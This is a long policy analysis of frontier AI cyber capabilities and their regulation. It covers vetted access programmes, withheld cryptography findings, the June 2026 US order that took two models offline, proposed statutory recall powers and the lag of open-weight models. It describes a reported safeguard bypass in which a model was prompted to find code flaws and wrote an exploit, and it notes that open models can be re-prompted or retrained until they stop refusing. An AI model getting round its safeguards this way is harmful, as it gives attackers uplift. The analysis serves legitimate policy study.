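Small firms face two obstacles, approval and price. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that together they would widen the divide between rich and poor defenders. Approval is probably the larger obstacle, because Mythos 5 launched at the same price per word as the public Fable 5. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* went some way towards reducing the cost by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

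These programmes serve independent and academic researchers poorly. An individual can get Blue, but Blue leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place, so a researcher without an approved organisation has to work with older models. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the biology filters removed and the cyber filters still on. This exception is well targeted, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need to write exploits, but a graduate student at a little-known university may still have trouble getting one of the few places.

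Allied countries' access depends on decisions made in California and Washington. Glasswing has foreign members, and OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure. But a foreign hospital can't rely on access that an American order can end overnight. Such an order ended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch.

Handing every decision to a government agency would remove developers' commercial conflict of interest but add delay and political favouritism. A law could instead let developers keep handling applications but set public admission criteria, require reasons for refusals and provide a quick appeal. Universities, professional bodies and allied governments could vouch for applicants the developers don't know. OpenAI's arrangement with Ukraine already runs through that country's digital ministry.

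### Restricting findings: the cryptography episode

Developers can also restrict access to what a model has discovered. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other affected a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened a system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings about cryptography that the internet relies on now.

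*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed reports of such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

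On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that American laboratories were not the only ones doing such research.

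They cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but objected to slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her on this point, because two companies had just found weaknesses independently.

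Secrecy can still delay others from finding the weaknesses, though probably not for long enough. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will take longer. Open-weight models have recently taken about five months to catch up in cyberattack. If they catch up about as quickly in mathematics, others will find the weaknesses before most organisations have moved.

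Withholding the details also led people to speculate. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described increasingly dire speculation in the absence of information, including fears that banks were weeks from disaster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Some companies knew more than others. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, as confirming that his company had received a briefing and couldn't share all the details.

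This is vetted access to information, which is harder to arrange than vetted access to a model. Someone who finds a software flaw can privately warn the software's maker, who can then release a fix. But a weak cryptographic method may have millions of users, and nobody can warn them all privately. The better course is to tell everyone what to replace without explaining how to attack it, as the NSA eventually did. A law could require developers to report such findings to the government promptly, and the government to publish advice within a fixed time.

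Both companies are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Goldwasser's argument applies more strongly here, because academic cryptographers test methods by attacking them. Unless these researchers get vetted access, the safeguards would hinder the people most likely to find the next weakness and publish a remedy.

### What a law could require

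Legislators could require a result, for example that outside testers with a stated budget fail to get serious help with a listed weapon or attack. Developers could then use whatever method worked best and change it as attackers adapted. Compliance would be hard to prove, since even 1,000 hours without a successful attack leaves considerable doubt. A developer punished only for letting attackers through would also refuse far too many legitimate requests. The required result should therefore include a limit on wrongful refusals, measured separately for professions such as biology and security research. Fable 5's launch filters might have met the standard for attacks but exceeded the limit on wrongful refusals for biologists.

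A law could instead require a specific technique, such as a classifier. Inspectors can easily check whether a company runs one, and a rival could no longer save money by turning its own off. But this requirement would have covered the main protection on Fable 5 and not the one on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training accounted for nearly all the refusals in OpenAI's test. Requiring specific techniques makes more sense for protecting model weights, because a regulator can't wait for a theft to find out whether the protection worked. It has to require particular practices, such as security keys for staff and a short list of people with access, and update those requirements regularly.

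The remaining option is a duty to verify users, much as banks check their customers. This makes repeated attempts harder and gives investigators a name to pursue. But a verified employee can still turn criminal, and a thief can take over a verified account, which is why OpenAI requires security keys. Britain's NCSC has found attackers buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers, so the duty would have to cover resale as well. Verification also creates a list of security researchers and what they are working on, which a hostile government would want.

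A duty to verify every user would end anonymous use of AI for homework and medical questions, just to control requests that hardly anyone makes. Legislators could instead require verification only for people who want the restricted functions, and hold the public version to the required result. Neither duty would do much to limit an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

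## Government power to delay, block or recall a model

If safeguards fail just before or after a launch, somebody has to decide whether the model should be available. In June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to take two models offline. It also persuaded OpenAI that month to delay the full release of another model. Congress had not passed a law for either purpose.

### Executive Order 14409

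President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary review for frontier models.

Section 3(a) requires agencies to find a way to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model scored. The assessments cover only cyberattack capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

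Under section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to review it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the total delay before public release can be longer than 30 days.

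Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The government therefore can't use the order to punish a developer for skipping the review, and a developer can't use it to challenge an unfair designation.

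The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that the review would gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems, making those systems a target for attackers.

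### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that on Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. The Decoder reports that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning.

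Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials say that Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

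Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter barred foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The bar took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account with an address in Ohio may belong to a Canadian student, and an American firm may share one account among staff from ten countries. The bar also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who might have worked on the repair.

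#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

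Both grounds were hard to justify. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technical information changes hands. People who ask Fable 5 questions receive answers but not the model's weights. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but that worry doesn't explain why the rule also covered ordinary users abroad, such as a nurse in Britain.

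An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has few other arguments.

#### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The outputs Amazon obtained therefore gave attackers no uplift over what they already had. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

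Officials disagreed. One said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had "proof". According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and had released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

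Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have obtained. Fable 5 had the skill of Mythos 5 behind a filter that had just let something through, while Haiku 4.5 had no such skill. On the evening of June 12, officials couldn't know how much more could get past the filter, and that uncertainty could justify a few days of urgent testing. It is harder to see why it justified cutting off Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted defenders. The government has not published the NSA's analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency found something worse.

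The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious bypass, and no agreed standard existed. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability and, on Anthropic's account, low on breadth. It might score high on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who cared most about ease of use could still have found the bypass alarming, so the scores would narrow such a dispute but not settle it.

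#### The withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it flagged harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the weakness in the original safeguards was a poor reason for a recall.

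*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions for lifting the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The commitment on protocols extends well beyond the bypass, because it gives the government a say in models Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic separately promised early access for government testers, staff to work with them and computing power for joint research. It had wanted closer cooperation before June, but it made these promises while its best products were offline.

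### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had asked for, and shared its partners' names with officials. OpenAI had planned a public launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". News reports on July 8 described the administration as giving a "green light" for the full release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

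At the start of August, the administration finished the framework required by the June order. An official confirmed this to reporters but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A report carried by AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

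The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework's text. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official as saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for publication. On November 1, *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reported that the White House cyber office had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and had refused to release any of them.

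The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. It adds that every other developer could see from the order against Anthropic what might happen if they refused. The administration calls the framework voluntary, and its own order disclaims any licensing power.

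The critics have the better argument about June. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request two weeks after officials shut down a competitor's product, and it would have been reckless to assume that the request was optional. There is less evidence about the period since August because the rules are secret. The critics' charge would be much weaker if a leading developer openly declined a review, released its model and faced no consequences. Publishing the framework might also weaken the charge, if the framework really does let developers refuse.

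### How the record fits a narrow rule

The table applies the five conditions for a surgical rule to the standing arrangement and to the order of June 12.

| Condition | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Names its hazards | Yes, cyberattack only | No reason given |
| Covers few models | Probably, but the threshold is secret | Two models, but all their users |
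| Acts on measured evidence | Possibly, but the test is classified | A reported bypass, which the NSA checked |
| Limits official discretion | No | No |
| Legislators can reverse or update it | Only by passing a new law | Only by passing a new law |

The letter covered few models, but its effect was very broad because so many people lost access. Anthropic said Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had presumably never asked it about software flaws.

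The administration's record is weakest on limiting its own discretion. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. That could mean that the model no longer helps hackers, or almost anything else, so a developer preparing its next model can't tell what "alignment" requires.

Commerce corrected its decision in eighteen days, faster than most lawsuits are resolved, and a badly drafted statute might have kept Fable 5 offline for longer. But the official who lifted the controls can restore them just as quickly, and does not have to publish a reason for either step.

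### Four ways to write the power into law

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected that it was not part of a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) restated the company's support for a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out such a process.

Its June framework had offered several options. The most restrictive would let an agency act only on four violations. Three are failures by the developer to complete the required reports and evaluations, to use an unbiased and qualified evaluator, and to give the evaluator enough time and access. The fourth is a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The agency would then ask a court for a fine, a ban on releasing further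 models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. If a catastrophe were imminent, restrictions could start before the court ruled and would end after a set period unless the court upheld them. The equal standards and fast appeals described earlier would also apply.

ARI would let a senior official in an office named by the statute, advised by technical staff, halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release, or recall it from the public. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

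Under a rule based on aircraft certification, a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough before releasing it. The government could block the release without proving that the model was dangerous, and the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it.

Under the remaining design, the developer decides whether to release a model and the government punishes violations later, as under the American state laws. In the EU, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act, and can fine a developer that refuses.

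### A model found risky two days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. At noon on Tuesday, an outside researcher reports that a simple prompt got past the cyber filter and that the model then wrote a working exploit for software many hospitals use for patient records. The company believes older models could have done the same. An independent test to settle the matter will take five days.

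| Design | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in June 2026 | Commerce secretary | No stated standard | Hours | Lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Anthropic's options | A court, at an agency's request | One of four listed violations | Days, or sooner with a provisional order | Fast court review |
| ARI's emergency order | A named official, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Immediate | Court ruling, then ordinary appeals |
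| Approval before release | The regulator | Developer must show safety | Immediate, if the regulator can suspend an approval | Depends on the statute |
| Penalties after release | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Nobody else can stop the launch | Defence in court later |

The evidence on Tuesday justifies a short delay but not a long one, so the order should ideally last about as long as the independent second test. Under the error rates assumed earlier, a single alarm is right 49% of the time, well above the 10% chance of danger that justifies a precaution. If the model also fails the second test, a longer ban makes sense. If it passes, the chance of danger falls to 9% (0.45 dangerous models for every 4.51 safe ones), and the company should be free to launch.

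ARI's design comes closest to this. The official signs the order on Tuesday afternoon, which stops Thursday's launch. The order would lapse on Friday afternoon, two days before the test ends, so to extend it the government has to go to court with the first result and an explanation of what the second will show. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which can be less than a 50% probability. A court could therefore extend the order based on one credible alarm. But the harm must also be present or imminent, and the company would argue that a model nobody can use yet poses no such threat. The statute should make clear that an imminent release of a dangerous model counts as imminent harm.

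Anthropic's narrowest option might fail to stop the launch. The agency can't act on its own view of the risk, and a tip from an outside researcher isn't one of the four violations, so the agency would have to wait for the developer or the official evaluator to agree that the model is dangerous. The agency could also act if the evaluator had asked for five more days and not got them, because giving an evaluator too little time is itself a violation. The fourth violation is poorly worded for this case. It concerns the risk of models "as deployed", so, read literally, it might not apply until the company had already launched. Anthropic presents these limits as options that can be combined, and Congress could let the agency act on its own judgement for orders lasting only a few days.

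Under pre-release approval, the regulator's response depends on whether it has already approved the model. If it is still reviewing the model, it can keep reviewing. If it has approved the model, it needs a separate power to suspend that approval, which raises the same questions about evidence and appeals. Aviation regulators also need both powers. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, then grounded the plane for 20 months after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also have to decide which of a developer's frequent updates need new approval.

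Penalties leave the launch decision to the company, which gains the most from launching. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $100 million in sales, and it sees a 5% chance that launching now will lead to a fine. Waiting would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $2 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.05). For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines in California and the EU fall far short of that. A company may still wait to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a less cautious one could reasonably expect to profit from taking the risk.

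The better designs also let officials act within hours, as Lutnick did with Fable 5. But under ARI's design, the official would have had to give a court a reason within three days. A judge could then have asked why the order covered Mythos 5 and whether Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing.

### Political favouritism

The Center for American Progress gives examples of how a president could abuse a secret power over model releases. Officials could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back a model while approving one from a company in which the president's family had invested.

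In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

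Some evidence weighs against retaliation. An investor in Anthropic raised the alarm, the government also restricted OpenAI's next model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. A security researcher quoted by Kahn thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. Retaliation remains possible, but the public record doesn't establish it. Published reasons for the order would have made retaliation easier to rule out.

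The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that any power to block releases will become a political tool, even if its designers mean well. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Yet Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and officials still shut the model down. They did so without a new power to block releases, using a law that Congress had written for exports.

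A new statute might not help either, because a president who disliked its limits could go back to export controls. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's release on these grounds, or attach the same safeguards to every route. The Center for American Progress favours the second approach, under which compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override would apply whichever law the government used.

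Competitors can also abuse this power. A company that warns officials about a competitor's model may be acting responsibly, trying to spoil a launch, or both. The law should let the developer see the technical evidence promptly, even if the source stays confidential. One of Anthropic's most convincing complaints is that it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of June 12.

### Error and delay

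At the error rates assumed above, about half of all emergency orders would stop a safe model. If 100 orders each lasted five days, they would stop about 49 dangerous models and make 51 safe ones unavailable for a combined 255 days, which seems worthwhile. If each order lasted six months, the safe models would be unavailable for a combined 25 years or so. Limiting the length of an order therefore does more to reduce the harm from errors than requiring near-certainty before issuing one.

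A mistaken recall usually does more damage than a mistaken delay, because people already depend on the model. According to Axios, the June shutdown left allies with weaker cyber capabilities. Officials should therefore specify in a recall order which functions or users it covers. They could have required Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model until the repair was ready, without interrupting other uses.

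*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that restricting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The concern is reasonable. If open-weight models catch up in about five months, a 30-day review of every new model uses up a fifth of that lead, and the review doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage that follows can last. Trusted partners can use the time to repair their software, but any time the model spends sitting in a queue is wasted. A law should therefore set a deadline for the whole process and let the government extend it only by giving a reason.

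Courts that must rule quickly need technical help. A judge asked to decide within days whether a bypass exposes a dangerous ability will probably defer to the NSA, especially if its evidence is classified. ARI's plan to have technical advisers inform the official doesn't solve this, since those advisers work for the government. The court could appoint its own expert with a security clearance, chosen in advance from a standing list.

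### Free speech

Blocking a model's release resembles what American courts call a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it reaches the public. Courts are more suspicious of these bans than of punishment after publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. The full court set the ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers have the same protection.

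Supporters of such rules usually answer the free-speech objection by arguing that a working exploit for hospital software is more a tool than a form of speech, and that a rule aimed at what a model can do doesn't restrict the opinions it can express. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks but less so for biology, where the dangerous output is often an explanation similar to those scientists publish in journals.

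Procedural safeguards can answer part of the objection. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly, to carry the burden of proof, and to hold back a film only briefly before the ruling. ARI's 72-hour order follows much the same pattern. The letter of June 12 met none of these requirements, and an approval system that put the burden of proof on developers would have trouble meeting the second.

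Secret conditions on a model's release are a greater danger to speech than a public order. The administration has issued an executive order against what it calls "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could privately demand changes to a model's political answers in return for permission to release it. Users would never learn why the answers had changed. A statute can guard against this by requiring the government to publish every condition it attaches to a release, except for technical details that would help an attacker, and by voiding any condition unrelated to a listed hazard.

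## Open-weight models, foreign developers and controls outside the model

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because its customers never held the model's weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, so a rule that covers a few American companies delays the spread of a dangerous capability only until someone, quite possibly abroad, publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

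### How long the delay lasts

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached a new open-weight model's score. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on December 3 at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported an average of four months for the first part of the year.

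The lag in cyberattack looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) gave that estimate in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the July study that produced the estimate of four to seven months, found that the lag depended on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI, the fact that Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 suggests that the gap has broadly held since July, while the ability of models that anyone can download has risen a great deal.

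Developers' own figures can make the gap look smaller than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a programming test that CAISI had written, so the model could not have seen the questions in training. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

None of these studies gives a lag for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The general lag is a weak substitute, because high scores on science questions are poor evidence of how much a model would help in a laboratory.

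The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, so many attackers would have to rent computing from a company that might notice them. That protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

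### What remains of the safeguards

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, attempted both exploits and network attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks but complied when testers asked again.

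CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on misuse because they measure only what a person can get by prompting the model. Someone who runs a private copy can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and faces no filters or account bans.

### Marginal risk and irreversible release

Supporters of open release argue that a regulator should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm a new open model adds to what closed models, older open models and ordinary tools already allow. If a capable hacking model is already online, publishing a slightly better one helps criminals little. Open release also lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and lets researchers study the weights directly. No developer or government can withdraw an open model overnight, which probably appealed to people who relied on Fable 5 in June.

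Defenders use these models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

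The marginal-risk argument is sound for a single release but misleading for a series, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June. Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5. If a series of releases raised the average from 11 steps to 28, developers could defend each one as a modest addition to what was already available, and the public would still end up with a model that can take over a small company's network. Comparing each new model with what defenders can currently withstand would avoid this problem.

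Regulators should also accept a smaller chance of serious harm as grounds for delaying an open-weight release, because a company that publishes weights too early can't correct the mistake. With a closed model, it can add a filter the next day. Some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote after a run of critical flaws in October that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, though he took the heavy workload of emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

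### Rules for publishing weights

The most useful option is to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes released their joint assessment on July 23, so a basic cyber test can fit in the time some developers already leave between offering a model online and publishing its weights. Moonshot's hosting limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and neither could have delayed publication of the weights if the results had been alarming. A mandatory test would need fuller access and should include a version of the model retrained to stop refusing requests.

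In a staged release, only chosen users have the model at first. Z.ai did this in August with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill with security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is long enough to learn what a model can do, but defenders need far longer to repair the flaws it finds, as the slow repairs under Project Glasswing have shown.

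A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. This works better for biology than for cyberattacks, because a model can write letters and software without training on papers about enhancing viruses, but exploit writing grows out of ordinary programming skill. On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says that cyber ability developed faster than it expected. Filtering the original data would probably not have prevented that development. Filtering is also a weaker barrier when users can give the model the missing papers, and it makes the model less useful to legitimate virologists.

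The remaining option is to have no special rule for open-weight models. This could mean exempting them, as the White House's voluntary reviews do. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report based on American coverage, adds that officials could include them later if their capabilities increase sharply. By then, someone may already have published the weights of a dangerous model. Having no special rule could also mean a law that applies one capability threshold to every covered model and counts only the safeguards that will still work after release. Only closed models could then rely on filters to pass. This law would restrict few models at present, but it would stop an American company from releasing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 until comparable open-weight models had made the restriction pointless.

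### Developers beyond the reach of American law

The harder problem is that most capable open-weight models come from China (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). American revenue thresholds would miss some of their developers even if courts could enforce the laws abroad. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, the company would not pass the state laws' $500 million threshold until 2028.

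American officials could pressure the companies that distribute Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American company, and the government could order such sites to remove a dangerous model. Honest users would lose access first, because an attacker could find a copy elsewhere.

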